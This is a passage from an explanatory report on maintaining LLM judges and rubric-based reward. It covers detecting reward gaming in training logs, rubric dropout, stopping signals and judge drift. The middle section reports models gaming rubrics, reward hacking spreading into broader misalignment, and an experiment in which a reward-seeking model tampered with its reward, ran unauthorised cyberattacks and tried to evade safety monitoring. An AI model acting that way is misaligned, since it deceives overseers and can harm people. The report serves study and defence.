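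They then built an agent to work out from training logs when gaming began. It saw the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early and late answers, guessed what the model was exploiting, counted how often that exploit appeared, and narrowed down when it started. Its best version found gaming in all six runs and was off by an average of 20 steps on when it began. Two simpler monitors, which looked at one step at a time, missed three of the six. Claude Code, a general coding agent, also found something in every run but was less accurate about the start. With Claude Opus as its model, it placed the start of the layout trick 180 steps too early.

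This comparison covers only runs where gaming occurred, so it gives no false alarm rate. A planted bias is also easier to find than several weak ones mixed together. The method is still practical because a team that keeps its training logs can run such an agent without collecting new labels.

### Hiding some of the criteria

A criterion that counts in every round is easy to exploit. If the judge accepts any answer with headings as "well organised", the model can earn that credit on every prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made such tricks less reliable by leaving a random 30% or 50% of the criteria out of the reward. The selection changed at every step, but all 16 answers to the same prompt were scored on the same criteria, so their scores remained comparable. The judge still graded the full rubric in one call, so the method needed no extra calls.

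GPT-4o-mini was the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token, graded the model on questions from other benchmarks. The table shows the average scores Sonnet gave late in training, between steps 400 and 600.

| Benchmark and model size | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| HealthBench-Hard, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
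| HealthBench-Hard, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| ResearchQA, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ResearchQA, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| ResearchQA, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout, and 16.4 points with 50% dropout. Stopping the model without dropout at its peak, when it scored 67.5, would have helped much more, so dropout is mainly useful to a team that can't tell when to stop training.

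Almost every figure comes from a single training run. The only repeated setting, the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, slightly below the 23.2 without dropout. The gains of one to three points on HealthBench-Hard could therefore be chance. The larger gains on ResearchQA are more convincing, and some level of dropout helped every model size there. With 60% dropout, the 8B medical model scored 27.7, below the run without dropout, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

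Dropout works less well if several criteria check the same thing in different words. If a rubric has three such criteria and the program drops each with 50% probability, it drops all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group together. They report a further gain of 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six settings, but for the 4B medical model they compared only the later run of each method. In the earlier runs, grouping scored lower (25.1 compared with 26.2).

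The researchers think that dropout adds the most noise to the reward of answers that beat the others on only one criterion, while an answer better on many criteria will usually win whichever ones remain. They present this as an idea rather than an established mechanism. Hiding criteria at random also can't penalise a fault that the full rubric never mentions. Scale AI employed several of this study's researchers too, and one of them also worked on Mahmoud's study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

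### Knowing when to stop

All three studies found that the training score could keep rising after the model had stopped improving, so a team needs another signal to tell when improvement has stopped. The simplest is whether the training score diverges from a second judge's score, which requires only occasional calls to an expensive model.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose one that needs no second judge, the self-internalization gap. The model writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in front of it. A program then calculates how probable the model finds those same answers with and without the rubric:

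gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with it)

The gap is normally negative because the answers are less likely without the rubric. As the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and came nearest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. With the weak judge, the gap stopped moving towards zero midway through training, though nothing in the training score indicated that training should stop.

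The gap measures only how well the model has learned the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the judges without rubrics preferred the original model. A second judge that uses the same rubric has the same weakness.

| Warning sign | What a team needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second judge's score stops rising | a stronger judge, preferably from another model family | errors that both judges share, and gaps in a shared rubric |
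| The self-internalization gap stops closing | the model's probabilities | faults in the rubric |
| An agent finds a new habit in the logs | saved answers and scores | subtle or mixed habits |
| People prefer the earlier model's answers | about 50 pairs of answers | faults that people overlook |

If people prefer the earlier answer 70% of the time, the 50 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting the decline. The comparison should be blind, and at least some readers should judge without the rubric.

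### Updating the judge along with the agent

When one of these signs appears, a team can go back to an earlier checkpoint or repair the judge and continue training. To repair the judge, the team compares the agent's early and late answers, identifies the new habit, and adds a criterion against it or corrects the judge's instructions. It then has to measure the judge's error rates again on the agent's latest answers.

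Some methods do part of this automatically. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a method by Rezaei and others that writes new criteria during training by comparing pairs of answers. They suggest trying it against the faults they found, but didn't test it. A model that writes criteria after reading the agent's answers may turn bad habits into requirements, as in Szymanski's study.

Updating the judge also makes the training score hard to interpret, because the score may drop only because the judge has become stricter. The team should therefore keep the second judge fixed and leave it out of training, as it does with held-out cases.

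### When cheating spreads

Most worryingly, a model trained on a faulty score may learn more than the particular trick that earned the reward. Reinforcement learning rewards what a model does, whatever its reason for doing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Similarly, a coding agent that passes tests by cheating might learn only that trick, or it might learn to seek high scores by any available means.

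In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* that a model that learns to cheat in training can also start behaving badly in other ways. Broad bad behaviour that develops from narrow training is usually called "emergent misalignment". *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) supports the link. Its models behaved worse in other tests from about the time they learned to cheat, and this change did not appear in training runs where the model never learned to cheat.

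One remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The idea is that a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn to break rules. In *Shallow Beliefs*, models trained this way cheated but scored about as well on the other tests as models that had never learned to cheat. The researchers also tried to teach the same belief beforehand through invented documents. The model adopted the belief and defended it in debate, but the documents didn't prevent the wider bad behaviour.

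*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide the bad behaviour until something in the context triggers it. A model may then pass ordinary tests but still behave badly when a prompt resembles its training, so the tests should include such prompts.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes a more extreme experiment. Researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring. It behaved well in tests without a clear grader, which suggests that it was pursuing rewards rather than causing harm for its own sake.

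That offers little reassurance to a team whose agent always works under an evaluator. The experiment deliberately used environments that were easy to cheat in, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model. But it does mean that a team should look for ways the agent could cheat before training starts, for instance by giving the untrained agent canary cases and reading its highest-scoring answers. If cheating appears during training, going back to a checkpoint from before it began is safer than penalising only the trick somebody noticed.

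## Keeping the standard steady over time

Scores from different months are comparable only if they mean the same thing in each. A score can move for four reasons.

- The agent changed. It has a new model or prompt, and its work is better or worse.
- The judge changed. The team upgraded its model or edited its prompt, or the provider altered the model without notice.
- The stream of work changed. The agent now gets harder tasks, or a different mix of them.
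- People's standards changed. Reviewers or customers reject work that they would once have accepted, or the reverse.

Rolling back the agent helps only if the agent got worse. A change in people's standards shows up in human labels and complaints, but it affects the judge's scores only once somebody rewrites the rubric. A steady pass rate can therefore hide growing disagreement between the judge and the people it stands in for.

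### Finding the cause

The main tool is an anchor set, a frozen collection of already judged work that the judge rescores regularly.

1. Look up what changed that month: the agent, the judge, either one's prompt, the rubric, or the program that reads the judge's replies.
2. Rescore the anchors with the current judge. The work and its labels are frozen, so if the verdicts move by more than they do between two runs of the same judge, the judge has changed.
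3. Score this month's work with the old judge too, if it is still available.
4. If the old judge also passes less of it, have the previous version of the agent attempt a random sample of this month's tasks. If it does just as badly, the tasks got harder. If it does better, the new agent is worse.
5. Have people relabel some of the anchors without seeing the earlier labels. If the new labels lean in one direction, people's standards have probably moved.

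Suppose the pass rate at the invented company falls from 92% to 88% in the month it upgrades its judge. With 1,000 changes a month, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 2.6 points, so something has probably changed. The company has 200 anchors, of which the old judge originally passed 184 (92%). The company now scores the anchors and this month's changes with both versions of the judge.

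| Anchors, old judge | Anchors, new judge | This month's work, old judge | This month's work, new judge | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 88% | 92% | 88% | the new judge is stricter |
| 92% | 92% | 88% | 88% | the agent got worse or the tasks got harder |
| 92% | 90% | 90% | 88% | both, about two points each |
| 92% | 92% | 92% | 88% | the new judge is stricter about a kind of work that the anchors lack |
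| 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% | something both judges share has changed, such as the program that reads their replies |

A random sample of only 200 changes with a 92% pass rate has a margin of error of 3.8 points, and the difference between two separate samples of that size has a margin of almost 6 points. But both judges score the same 200 anchors, so only the anchors on which they disagree matter for the comparison. McNemar's test gives the probability that those disagreements would split at least this unevenly if the two judges were equally strict.

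| Anchors that went from pass to fail | From fail to pass | Net fall | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 4 points | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 4 points | 4% |
| 14 | 6 | 4 points | 12% |

A four-point fall can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how many verdicts flipped in the other direction. A two-point fall is only four anchors, too few to establish anything. For small differences, the company should rely on the 1,000 current changes that both judges scored.

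The anchors' human labels show whether a stricter judge is also a better one. Suppose 160 of the anchors are good and 40 are bad.

| | Good anchors passed | Bad anchors passed | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 154 | 30 | 184 |
| New judge, if it catches more bad work | 154 | 22 | 176 |
| New judge, if it rejects more good work | 146 | 30 | 176 |

If the old judge also passes only 88% of this month's work, that four-point drop would mean the share of good changes had fallen by about 19 points. The company's judge is lenient, so its pass rate falls much less than quality does.

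A change in the mix of tasks can produce the same drop. Suppose the judge passes 95% of the agent's maintenance changes and 80% of its new features. If 80% of the work is maintenance, the overall pass rate is 92%. If maintenance falls to 53% of the work, the overall rate falls to 88%, although the agent does as well as before on each kind of task. Comparing pass rates within each kind of task reveals this without any new labels.

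### Upgrading the judge

Newer judges are not reliably stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had consecutive versions of three open models score research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor by about 0.3 standard deviations. The newer Gemma model was stricter by 0.3 standard deviations on the anchor proposals, but on a larger pool the difference was only 0.1, which could be chance.

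The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals in the pool the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. The average score alone would not have revealed this failure. The same model used a normal range of scores on 48 pieces of code, so a team has to test a new judge on the kind of work it will judge.

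Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, each with its own remedy.

| What changed | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The level | scores rise or fall but the ranking holds | adjust the pass mark using the anchors |
| The ranking | the two versions rank work more differently than two runs of one version do | rescore the old work or keep the old judge |
| The resolution | most work gets the same score | don't use the new judge |

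They propose checking for all three with about 200 judge calls on anchors that include known good and known bad work. When they tried this on the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the newer model was stricter, and the two versions disagreed about whether to accept 12.5% of the anchors. The versions disagreed on 33% of 220 other proposals, so the anchors badly understated the change. Adjusting the scores with the anchors reduced the disagreement on those proposals to 19%.

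The limits in this procedure are provisional, because the researchers settled them after seeing much of their data. Their test for a changed ranking also seems too sensitive. It flags every pair of versions for which they report the necessary figures, including the GPT pair, which they say needs only an adjustment. For a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts, counting the flipped verdicts is simpler.

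Upgrading the judge model can also make old and new scores incomparable without making the judge more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared consecutive releases of the MiniMax model on the same sets of judgments and found no significant difference in accuracy in any of nine comparisons. It recommends logging the judge's raw replies and how the program handles replies it can't parse, because otherwise a change in formatting can look like a change in judgment.

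To decide whether an upgrade is worthwhile, a team can run both versions on recent work and have people label only the items on which the versions disagree, since the rest can't affect the comparison. If the versions disagree on 80 of 1,000 changes, and the new one is right on 50 of those and the old one on 30, the new one is more accurate by 20 in 1,000, or two percentage points.

### Catching a silent change

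A provider may alter a model without telling anyone, so some anchors have to go through the judge all the time. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a monitor that does this. It tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human label, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and works like a gambler who bets that the judge has changed. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

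1 + λ × (usual gap − new gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using earlier anchors only. This version bets that the judge has become stricter, and a matching one bets that it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five criteria and two directions there are ten such bets, so raising an alarm at 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 10%, however often anyone looks.

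The common alternative is to repeat an ordinary significance test after every new anchor. In Li's simulations, repeated testing raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams of chatbot answers where nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method.

The monitor needs many anchors. The table shows how often it detected a real change of judge, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. This change raised most scores by less than a tenth of the scale.

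| Anchors | How often the judge rescored one | Detected on chatbot answers | Detected on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | after every 20 items | 4 of 60 runs | 4 of 60 |
| 150 | after every 8 items | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | after every 5 items | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

Even with 200 anchors, detection typically took about 500 items, or two weeks at the invented company's pace. Having too few anchors can also lead a team to blame the product when the judge has changed. In a test that artificially made the judge much harsher, the monitor with 50 anchors wrongly pointed to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the falling scores set off the main quality alarm before the anchors had moved far enough. Waiting longer before blaming the product helps. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, waiting up to 300 items instead of 50 reduced the wrong verdicts on chatbot answers from 29 to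 10 in 120 runs.

If both alarms go off close together, the monitor attributes the change to the judge, so it can miss an agent that got worse at the same time. The team then has to score the recent work with a judge it still trusts.

### When the judge stays the same but the work changes

A judge can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, all the judges did worse on the newer answers. Retraining on newer answers consistently helped, so part of the problem was outdated training data. Strong models' mistakes may also be harder to spot.

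As the work a fixed judge sees changes, the judge can lose agreement with the standard people want it to apply. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call this judge drift. They address it by continually rewriting the judge's prompt in response to human feedback.

They tested it on conversations between customers and shop chatbots, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and use of personal information. Each run had 500 turns, and the typical human rating changed abruptly after turn 214. The judge was either GPT-5.4-nano or a version of Gemma 4. A program rewrote the prompt up to six times, at turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417, using only the ratings available by then.

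The table shows the GPT judge's median error, in points, on one of three types of stream. The last row is approximate because it is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| How the program changed the prompt | Before the shift | Just after it | After the next rewrite | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the rubric | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Rewrote the instructions, then chose examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
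| Added rules and examples, then rewrote the rubric | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Left it alone | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Rewriting the judge's prompt roughly halved its error before the shift. Much of that gain disappeared after the shift, but most of it came back by the end. The judge that kept the original prompt made less error after the shift, so this stream had become easier for it. The rewritten prompts may have fitted the earlier conversations too closely. Kleinkop and colleagues consider their results consistent with this explanation, but their experiment doesn't establish it. On another type of stream, the judge with the original prompt did get worse. A team that keeps adjusting its judge should therefore keep running the original prompt on a sample to see whether the adjustments still help.

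Token use varied widely. In runs without a shift, the most accurate method for the Gemma judge used about 18.7 million tokens per run, or 37,000 per conversation turn. A larger version used 26.3 million and was no more accurate. In a small test of the rubric method, rewriting the prompt whenever recent errors grew too large gave an average error of 0.47, compared with 0.53 on a fixed schedule, but it required more rewrites.

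These figures omit the program's largest requirement, an immediate human rating for every turn. A team with that many ratings would hardly need a judge. With a few dozen labels a month, recalibration would be slower and probably less accurate.

### When people's ratings move

Human labels are not a fixed reference either. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Each wave included six AI-generated ideas and one human-written control idea, taken from a recent paper in the researcher's field. The control idea was the same in both waves, but the researchers didn't know that an idea would return.

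After the first wave, the team adjusted an LLM evaluator to match the ratings and used it to choose the second wave's AI ideas from the same pool. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, but the rating of the unchanged control idea also rose, by 0.44 points. Subtracting each person's change on the control turned the gain into a change of −0.16 points.

The evidence that standards rose or fell is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 95% interval for the control's rise runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The corrected result is just as uncertain, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a real gain of 0.29 is still possible. In this study, the raw gain can't be distinguished from a change in the raters, but that doesn't mean adjusting the evaluator was useless.

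There is stronger evidence that individual raters are inconsistent. One person's rating of the same idea had to change by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident that the change was more than noise. They detected no change in the relative importance people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. This suggests that the criteria in a team's rubric may stay valid longer than the pass mark.

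### Getting used to machine-made work

People who read an agent's work every day may start to see its habits as normal. A reviewer who has approved hundreds of long-winded changes may stop objecting to them. Human labels would then agree more closely with the judge's verdicts because the reviewer had become less strict, even though the judge hadn't improved. Expectations can also rise, so work that impressed people a year ago may now look mediocre.

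Zhang and colleagues think that seeing AI-generated ideas may have changed how participants rated the human-written one, but their design can't separate this effect from growing familiarity with the form. If the human-written control was rated higher only because the AI ideas were weak by comparison, its rise isn't evidence that participants had become more generous towards the AI ideas too. Their correction, which subtracts that rise, would then hide a real gain. A team should therefore use both human and machine-made controls.

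Some of the human controls should date from before the agent arrived. It also helps to have someone who rarely sees the agent's output label a few items. If the regular reviewers have become more tolerant of repetitive code and the outsider has not, the reviewers have probably adapted to the agent's output. Old work is an imperfect reference because projects also raise their standards for good reasons. This may partly explain why the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human changes their projects had once merged.

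### When the standard should change

A fixed standard becomes outdated. If the kettle shop extends its refund deadline from 30 days to 60, a judge using the old rubric would reject correct replies. An agent can also learn to pass a fixed standard, especially if the team optimises against it, until nearly everything passes and the score no longer separates good work from bad.

If the standard changes every month, nobody can tell whether the agent is improving. A rise in its score from 85% to 90% means little if the team dropped two difficult criteria in between.

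Good reasons to change a rubric include a new policy, a harmful fault that no criterion covers, and a criterion that the agent meets only in its literal wording. A falling pass rate is not a good reason by itself. People revise their criteria while drafting a rubric, but once they use it to decide what ships, each revision should have a reason that someone can check later.

The team can keep a record of progress by scoring at least one month's work with both rubrics.

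| | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | 88% | 90% | – |
| New rubric | – | 81% | 84% |

The agent's work improved by two points from April to May under the old rubric and by three from May to June under the new one. The new rubric alone caused the drop from 90% to 81%. Adding the two gains gives only a rough estimate of total progress, because a point may be harder to earn on one rubric than on the other. Rescoring April's work with the new rubric and comparing it with June's gives a more accurate measure.

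### Rules for rubrics, anchors and labels

No study has tested a complete maintenance schedule, so the numbers here are starting points.

For rubrics and judges:

- Give every rubric a version number, a date, a reason for the change and an example of work whose verdict it changes.
- Store the rubric version with each score, along with the exact judge model, its prompt and settings, and the version of the program that reads its replies.
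- Use a dated version of the judge model where the provider offers one. Even then, keep rescoring anchors, because the provider may change how it runs the model.
- Change the judge, the rubric and the agent in different months if possible. If two have to change together, score the same work with every combination.

For anchors:

- Start with about 200, covering each common kind of work and including enough bad examples to measure specificity.
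- Keep them out of the agent's reach and out of any program that optimises the agent or the judge.
- Replace about 50 every three months with recent work, and score the outgoing and incoming anchors with the same judge so that the change of anchors doesn't look like a change in the judge.
- Keep another 50 permanently for long comparisons. If a policy change makes an old label wrong, record a new label beside it rather than overwriting it.

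Human labelling can follow a calendar, with extra work whenever something changes.

| When | What people label |
|---|---|
| Every month | about 60 random recent items, enough to estimate the share of good work within 10 points |
| Every three months | the incoming anchors, mixed with 100 old ones whose labels they can't see |
| When the judge or its prompt changes | items on which the old and new versions disagree |
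| When the agent changes substantially | about 100 items from the new agent, including some that the judge rejected |
| When complaints rise but the pass rate doesn't | items that the judge passed and customers complained about |

Some of the old anchors will get different labels because people are inconsistent. If ten of the 100 change, and nine of those go from good to bad, standards have probably become stricter. A split of eight to two could easily be chance, so the team should leave the rubric alone and look again in three months.
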